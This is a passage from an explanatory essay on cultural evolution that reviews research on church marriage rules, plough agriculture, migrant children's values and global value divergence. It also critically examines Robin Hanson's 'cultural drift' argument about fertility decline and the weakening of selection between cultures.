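Talhelm and Dong think the gap between north and south is larger than the gap between the farms partly because southern villages built up institutions such as family clans over many generations. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, argue that in Europe the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, weakened such institutions. From about 500, it banned marriage between more and more relatives, eventually including sixth cousins. It also forbade polygamy and legal adoption, opposed arranged marriages and often required new couples to set up their own household. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small, independent families.

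Someone in a clan does well by obeying her elders and favouring her relatives. Someone without a clan has to find partners among strangers, so it helps to be fair to them and trust them. Schulz and colleagues therefore predicted that people whose countries spent longer under the Western Church would be more individualistic, less obedient and more trusting of strangers. Across countries, years under the Church correlated at 0.63 with a scale combining 17 such measures.

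Schulz and colleagues also compared people within countries, who share a government and most of their laws. In Italian provinces where cousins had married twice as often as in others, people donated about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 inhabitants. The average was 28. Fewer than 30% of people used cheques in the provinces with the most cousin marriage, compared with more than 60% in those with almost none. Both results held after the researchers allowed for schooling, and the second also held after allowing for income and wealth.

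But the regions the Church reached were not chosen at random. Its marriage rules may have taken hold most easily where people were already less attached to their clans, in which case the values came before the rules. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that causes are hard to establish without a decisive natural experiment.

### Ploughs and women's work

In 1970, the economist Ester Boserup proposed that farming tools shaped ideas about men and women. Where people farmed with hoes and digging sticks, women did much of the work in the fields. Ploughing takes more strength, so where people used ploughs, men tended to do the farming and women worked in and around the home. People could then have come to believe that women belong there.

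Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) found in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* that descendants of plough farmers hold less equal views about men and women today. Fewer women in these groups have jobs, run businesses or enter politics. The pattern holds between countries, between districts of the same country and between ethnic groups in the same district.

A society that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this possibility, Alesina and colleagues estimated the plough's effect using only the part of plough use predicted by how well the land suited the crops that ploughs help most. That suitability depends largely on soil and climate, and people's ideas about women don't affect the climate. The result was similar.

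This is good evidence against reverse causation, but the argument holds only if suitable land affected gender roles solely through the plough. The same land might also have supported denser populations or stronger states, and either could have changed the position of women.

### What the children of migrants keep

Most descendants of plough farmers now work in jobs where physical strength matters little. If people's values depended only on their own conditions, their ancestors' tools should make no difference. To test this, Alesina and colleagues studied children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among people born and raised in the same country, those whose ancestors used ploughs had less egalitarian beliefs about gender roles.

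Schulz and colleagues did the same with more than 13,000 adults in Europe whose mothers had immigrated. They compared only people living in the same country, and measured the differences in standard deviations (the typical spread between individuals).

| Outlook | For every 1,000 years the mother's country spent under the Western Church | For every 1,000 years under the Eastern Church |
|---|---|---|
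| Individualism and independence | +0.24 | +0.35 |
| Conformity and obedience | −0.29 | −0.53 |
| Trust in other people | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Belief that other people are fair | +0.16 | +0.02 |

Suppose we pick two of these people at random, and one's mother came from a country with 1,000 more years under the Western Church than the other's. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 means that the first person is the more individualistic of the two about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if background made no difference. The effect is real but too small to predict any one person's values well.

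The last column is a problem for the theory. The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, banned cousin marriage less widely than the Western Church and enforced its rules half-heartedly, so Schulz and colleagues expected it to have much weaker effects. It did across countries, but among the children of immigrants, three of its four estimated effects are larger than the Western Church's. The estimates are too imprecise to show that these effects really are larger, but something other than the marriage rules may be involved.

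The evidence on family structure is more consistent. Schulz and colleagues repeated the analysis with people whose mothers came from countries that had spent less than 120 years under the Western Church. Stronger kinship ties in the mother's country were still associated with less individualism and more conformity, by about as much as before, though the smaller sample made some of the estimates uncertain. They also compared people whose families came from the same country but spoke different languages at home, and those from ethnic groups with stronger kinship ties were more conforming. Because these families came from the same country, its wealth or laws can't explain the difference.

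These results are the best evidence that people inherit some of their values, because the children grew up under the same national conditions and still differed. They don't completely rule out a direct response to conditions, since a girl whose parents expect to choose her husband grows up under different conditions from her classmates. Genes could also contribute, and people who emigrate may not be typical of their country. The small effects fit the low correlations between parents and children in the German twin study.

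The evidence from immigrants' children also covers only one generation. The Church's campaign was most intense before 1500, about twenty generations ago. If 90% of each generation had copied the one before, and the rest had taken their values from new conditions, only 12% of the original effect would be left. It seems more likely that small families also lasted, and that people living in them kept benefiting from the values that suited them. If so, the values would have had to outlast the conditions that favored them only when a family moved away.

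Inheritance is necessary for selection, but it doesn't show that selection took place. If bishops imposed a rule and parents then taught it for centuries, it would leave the same traces in migrants' children whether or not it had ever helped anyone.

### Ancestral environments and ancestral diversity

Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, combine selection and inheritance in one theory. When people moved or changed their way of life, their inherited culture no longer fitted their surroundings. Parents then adapted what they taught their children, groups borrowed from each other, and people with better-suited traits left more descendants. One prediction is that societies should differ more today if their ancestors lived in more different environments.

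Their other two predictions are about diversity. Humans spread out of Africa in steps, and each group that left took only part of its parent group's variety. If each took 80% of the stories and customs, a group five steps away would have about a third of the original ones (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Galor and colleagues predict that populations with different amounts of variety at the start adapted differently and so drifted further apart. They also predict that more varied populations still have more varied cultures, even though living in one place under shared norms makes people more alike.

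They tested these predictions with folk tales, music, the ways people picture common concepts, and surveys of norms, values and attitudes. The results broadly supported all three. Their earlier study, *The Impact of the Prehistoric Out of Africa Migration on Cultural Diversity*, used a catalogue of 958 oral traditions and found less varied folklore among peoples further from East Africa along the migration routes. Crisostomo-Wainstock found that societies with similar songs also resemble each other in other customs, which supports using music to measure culture.

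The link with ancestral environments supports inheritance, because a direct response to conditions would depend on where people live now. The link with ancestral diversity is harder to interpret. People can replace lost stories within a few generations, so something must have kept some peoples' stories more varied than others' for tens of thousands of years. Genetic diversity also falls along the same migration routes, so cultural inheritance is hard to tell from genetic inheritance. A people with many kinds of folk tale also doesn't necessarily disagree more about honesty or obedience. Of the measures Galor and colleagues used, only the surveys deal with values directly.

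### Countries that grew richer and further apart

Wealth is the most familiar candidate for a common cause. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as people become more secure, they care less about obedience to the group and more about expressing themselves. If wealth alone shaped values, countries' values should become more alike as poorer countries catch up.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries grew further apart on most of the questions they studied. They used surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and measured how widely the countries' averages were spread on each of the 40 questions about values that every round had included. The spread grew for 27 questions, most for those about tolerance and obedience. It more than doubled for whether homosexuality is justifiable and grew by 42% for whether children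 should learn to obey. Between each country's first survey and its last, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Wealth still matters, since countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values in every round of the survey. But it doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Canada and Hong Kong both went from about $25,000 per person in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. Over about the same period, the share of people who thought it important for children to learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell slightly in Canada.

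So a country's income can't by itself explain its values. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that a long history, including the Church's marriage rules, gave Western countries an identity built around individual freedom, and that growing wealth strengthened it. If so, these values are partly inherited. But income is only a rough measure of how people live, and Hong Kong's older residents grew up much poorer than Canada's. If people form their values when young, Hong Kong may just be at an earlier stage of the same change. Also, in 33 countries surveyed in each decade, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not clearly after that.

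Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values. The association between geographic closeness and similarity of values rose from 0.16 in the first round of the survey to 0.35 in the last. Neighbours may be copying each other, or their living conditions may be becoming more similar. National averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

Values may also change before wealth does. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* contrasts the theory that prosperity must come first with the theory that economies couldn't grow until strong religious customs and hostility to outsiders had weakened. In the second theory, values change the conditions people live in, as in Rigoli and Lennon's active pathway.

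Oil states offer a rough test of whether wealth weakens religion, because they got rich from oil without people having to change their values first. Jackson and Medvedev note that rising wealth hasn't made Middle Eastern countries less religious, and that in some of them religiosity has risen along with it. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich long enough for religion to weaken. Or people there may value their religion partly because it distinguishes them from the West, in which case more wealth and influence could make them hold on to it more firmly.

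## Whether selection still favours useful values

When living conditions change, values that once suited people can start to do harm. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that competition between cultures used to correct such values but no longer does. He calls the result cultural drift, in which a culture's values keep changing and selection doesn't correct the changes. His main example is that people in most of the world now have small families.

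Hanson's reasoning is coherent, but he has few measurements of how strong selection was in the past or is now. His argument also makes it easy to confuse whether a value increases the number of people who hold it with whether it is good for them or morally right. A village that marries off its daughters at 14 may outgrow its neighbours while the girls are miserable, and monks may be happy in their monastery but leave no descendants.

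### Why whole cultures have to compete

A person can't try out a new marriage law alone, as she could a new recipe, because the law applies to everyone. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson explains that selection can improve such norms only if societies differ in them and those with better norms do better. For example, selling a kidney is legal only in Iran, so Iran is the only country others can watch to learn whether legal sales work well.

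Hanson compares cultures to species. Members of a species must share certain features to mate, so those features improve mainly when some species die out and others multiply. He says that more of today's life descends from species in small, broken-up habitats, such as reefs and rivers, than from species in large ones. Industries with many small firms also innovate more than industries with a few big ones. He concludes that competition between cultures matters more than change within them.

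The comparison between cultures and species is loose, because cultures borrow from each other far more freely. Ivan objected that a company's finance department may have more in common with other finance departments than with its own engineers. Hanson replied that norms apply at different scales, from a family to the whole world, and that he worries about the ones people enforce over very large areas. This version of the argument is better because it doesn't depend on cultures having clear borders.

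Selection on such norms depends on four conditions. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares them to the conditions for keeping a car on the road. He thinks all four have worsened.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct cultures | hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | a few hundred national cultures, and one elite culture that dominates them |
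| What happens to a culture with harmful norms | war, famine or disease weakens it and neighbours replace it | it rarely disappears, but may have fewer children |
| How fast surroundings change | population doubles in about 1,000 years | the world economy doubles in under 20 years |
| How fast people change their norms | slowly, because most try to keep the old ways | fast, because activists and youth movements seek change |

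Some invented numbers show how these conditions work together. Suppose that in each generation 2% of healthy cultures adopt a harmful norm, while 20% of the cultures that have one collapse and healthy neighbours take their place. The share *x* of cultures with a harmful norm settles where gains equal losses:

0.02(1 − *x*) = 0.2*x*

This gives *x* = 9%. If 10% of healthy cultures adopt a harmful norm in each generation and only 2% of the unhealthy ones collapse, the share of unhealthy cultures settles at 83%. If there is only one culture, it has no healthy neighbour to replace it once it adopts a harmful norm.

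Hanson's account of 1700 is doubtful, though. He says that neighbours quickly replaced a peasant culture that went wrong, but competition took at least 500 years to spread one useful practice, by the New Guinea estimate. That might have been just fast enough to keep up with surroundings that changed over a thousand years. Peasant cultures were also less independent than he suggests. The Western Church had imposed the same marriage rules on much of Europe long before 1700, and Hanson himself mentions Christianity as a possible exception.

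It is also unclear how much variety the world has lost. In surveys since 1981, countries have moved further apart on most questions about values. Hanson could reply that the elites he meets everywhere are much alike, and that many of the remaining differences, such as food and holidays, hardly affect which groups grow. When Ivan asked for a measure of variety, Hanson said the hard part was deciding how much each kind of difference should count. He thinks any reasonable measure would show a vast loss, but nobody can check this until someone chooses a measure.

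### Random change and the pull of human nature

Hanson uses "drift" for two processes. Norms may change at random, which will usually make a well-adapted culture worse. People may also slip back towards what comes naturally once selection no longer keeps them from it. Hanson suggests that rich societies are returning to the ways of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less work, war, religion and childbearing.

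Some readers of Overcoming Bias objected that biologists don't use "drift" for change that has a direction. One described the change as selection at two levels, in which what benefits individuals wins out over what benefits their group. Others replied that in statistics and ordinary speech, drift can have a direction. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects the remedy. If individuals gain by breaking useful norms, better enforcement could help even without more competition between cultures.

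The return towards human nature looks much like cultural attraction. In the earlier example of two rules for dividing food, equal sharing settled at 28% instead of 70% when dividing by rank brought success. If learners then stopped favouring successful people, equal sharing would return to 70%, as Hanson's argument implies, but many people would consider that an improvement.

Hanson's emphasis has changed. In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he discussed falling fertility as a symptom of drift in basic values. A month later, in a post excerpted in Lifeboat's *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he suggested that "maladaptive culture" might be a better name for this drift. By 2025 he described a return to human nature as well as random change, and he has since written more about remedies and how people should judge morals. In October 2026, he wrote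 that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation".

### Why small families became normal

Hanson came to the idea of cultural drift after counting about half a dozen cultural trends that reduce fertility and wondering why so many had the same effect. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews more specific explanations from researchers on cultural evolution. Over the past 200 years, people with very different religions and economies have increasingly limited their families to about two children or fewer.

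According to one explanation, people copy those with prestige, who tend to have small families. People who spend years becoming a chief executive or a professor have less time to raise children, but many more people imitate them. Teachers are especially well placed to pass on their values because they spend their days with other people's children. A pupil who copies her teacher's ambition may have only one child as a result, even if she never valued a small family for its own sake.

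The evidence for copying is mixed. Colleran reports strong effects consistent with copying in places where the decline in fertility was well advanced, such as rural Poland, but researchers have had trouble finding it where the decline had only begun, as in rural Ethiopia. Copying may therefore explain the spread of small families better than their origin, and most of the models simply assume that high-status people were the first to have fewer children.

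Parents may instead have worked out the costs for themselves. If good jobs require long schooling, two educated children may do better than six uneducated ones, and a rich couple's small family is then useful evidence of what works. It would be hard to tell whether the neighbours were imitating the couple or learning from them. Shenk and colleagues, whom Colleran cites, compared several models and found stronger support for the economic ones.

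Newson and colleagues propose that families became smaller because people lost contact with their kin. Relatives share genes, so they may encourage each other to have children slightly more than friends or colleagues do. In a village full of relatives, even slight encouragement can keep large families normal. As people move away, go to school and work with strangers, they hear less of it, and the norm gradually shifts towards smaller families. This fits the history of modernisation, but studies of how relatives affect fertility have produced very mixed results. Relatives may also disagree about births, for instance if a grandmother expects to do the childcare.

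In a model by Kendal and colleagues, a preference for small families can spread even against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform. In another model, contact with educated groups spreads the preference to less educated neighbours. That could explain why fertility fell at lower and lower levels of development as the decline spread, especially among neighbours with the same language or religion.

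None of these explanations requires cultural selection to have weakened. A preference for small families still spreads by selection if copying spreads it faster than having fewer descendants reduces it, though this is not the kind of selection Hanson wants. Competition between countries may also have helped it spread. Colleran notes that low fertility has helped countries become richer, partly by temporarily raising the working-age share of the population, and that other countries may have copied the successful ones. Hanson would then be right that small families leave people with fewer descendants but wrong about why small families spread.

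Having fewer descendants also doesn't necessarily mean being worse off. Goodman and colleagues, in a study that Colleran cites, found that low fertility in a modern society reduced the number of descendants but raised their social position.

### Whether large families are reversing the trend

If children always took their preferences from their parents, large families would eventually become normal again, because people who wanted them would have more children. Kolk and colleagues found this in a model where 80% of people started with a preference for small families. Small families lasted only if children could acquire preferences their parents didn't have and if new ways of life kept making small families attractive.

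Hanson expects insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) to reverse the trend. He told Ivan that the Amish have doubled every 20 years for over a century and now number 400,000. That is about one person in 20,000 worldwide, so they have hardly affected the global trend yet. At the same rate, they would reach 8 billion in just under 300 years.

But this growth depends on how many children stay as well as how many are born. As an invented example, suppose each couple raises six children and a generation lasts 25 years.

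| Share of children who stay | Growth per generation | Time to grow from 400,000 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 times | about 280 years |
| 60% | 1.8 times | about 420 years |
| 40% | 1.2 times | about 1,360 years |
| one-third | none | never |

People who leave a group may have many descendants who don't share its values. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by Hanson's interviewer, mentions that by some counts about 10% of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans. Few of them live by Puritan rules. Hanson also compares the Amish to the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by doubling every 20 years for three centuries. But Christians converted many adults, so their success doesn't show that high birth rates are enough.

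Readers of Overcoming Bias called the Amish projection naive, and some argued that such groups depend on the societies around them. Hanson replied that he had called it a "straightforward projection" because it was naive. He considers it more likely than any other specific scenario, but not very likely.

Hanson also predicts that innovation will stop as the population shrinks, which Nothing Human considers the weakest part of his argument. The UN projects that world population will peak around 2080. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, who developed one of them, says its results aren't a forecast. Boyd and Richerson think that universities and similar institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that AI could replace the missing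 researchers, and he has said on Overcoming Bias that he is "a bit more optimistic" about solving cultural drift if human-level AI arrives before civilisation declines.

### What "maladaptive" means

Calling a value maladaptive requires a standard. When a reader asked Hanson for one, he answered that people whose behaviour isn't adaptive soon have no descendants, so anyone with aims for their distant descendants needs adaptive behaviour first. In his older Overcoming Bias post *On Evolved Values*, he warns against counting a habit as a success just because it is spreading. If someone persuades the world to wear more purple but the rest of her way of life dies out, wearing purple will probably decline too.

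*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an essay about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, points out that if the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. Hanson says he fears losing things such as liberal attitudes and the products of modern civilisation, but these matter mainly to people who already share his culture. He partly accepts this. In the interview, he advised people to choose the few things they care about most and combine them with a way of life that lasts.

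That is sensible advice for someone who wants her values to survive, but it doesn't mean she must have many children. A childless teacher may pass her values on to hundreds of pupils. One of Hanson's readers noted that slavery lost support because people changed their minds, without many people dying. Even a value that lasts may be wrong or dangerous, as the acceptance of slavery was for thousands of years. Another reader gave the example of nuclear weapons, which help a country to survive but raise the risk of a war that could kill everyone.

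### Firms, migrants and second thoughts

Competition hasn't stopped everywhere. Firms still go bankrupt, cities and countries still attract newcomers or lose residents, and Hanson agrees that technology and business practices are improving at record rates. He worries about norms that a firm or a city can't change alone. Migrants choose between countries with different norms, but a country can attract them and still have too few births to last.

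In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues almost the opposite of Hanson. Tan claims that competition has become more intense but selects for proxies, simple measures that stand in for a real goal. For example, a university that hires whoever publishes most may get more papers and fewer discoveries. Like Hanson, Tan thinks people are losing variety they will need later. But if Tan is right, harsher competition could make things worse.

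People can also learn from experience that a norm is harmful and drop it, without their culture being destroyed. In the example with 83% of cultures in trouble, if another 20% of the unhealthy cultures reformed themselves in each generation, the share with a harmful norm would settle at 31%. One reader of Overcoming Bias pointed to working from home, which researchers had long recommended but which became common only when the pandemic forced people to try it.

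Hanson doubts that moral reasoning does this often. Overcoming Bias' *your conscience is not a moral oracle* argues that people's moral feelings come mostly from their genes, parents and teachers, so they show at best that a view has lasted a long time, and even less when views change quickly. Hanson thinks that copying successful societies was the main source of improvement in modern times, but that this source has mostly run out because societies have become so alike. He would give much more weight to markets that forecast a society's future success. But someone would first have to decide what counts as success, which is itself a moral question.

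### Measuring whether selection has weakened

Biologists can separate selection from other kinds of change with the Price equation, which also works for cultures:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the share of a group that holds a value, w is how many times larger the group becomes, and Δz is the change in the share within the group. A bar and E both mean an average over groups of equal starting size, and Cov measures whether groups with a larger share of holders grow more. In the earlier example of two villages, group growth added 6 percentage points to the overall share of people who value food-sharing, and copying within the villages subtracted 5.

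Hanson claims that the part due to group growth used to be large for important norms and is now small. Historians could test this by recording the marriage and inheritance customs of many villages around 1700, then tracing how each village grew, who joined it and who left. Others could do the same for religious groups and countries today. If growth still depends on norms as much as it did then, selection between groups hasn't weakened. To measure copying between groups, they would also need to record who adopted which norm from whom.

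The most useful data on fertility would come from following children born into high-fertility groups until they have families of their own. If most stay and have as many children as their parents did, those groups will keep growing as a share of the population. If they leave or have smaller families, Hanson's projection will fail.

Even good data on growth wouldn't show whether the favoured norms help people. To find out, researchers would have to choose a separate standard in advance, such as how many children survive or how satisfied adults are with their lives. They could then compare how long communities in 1700 kept norms that did badly by that standard with how long communities keep such norms now. If communities now drop them sooner, people may be correcting harmful values faster than famine and war once eliminated them.
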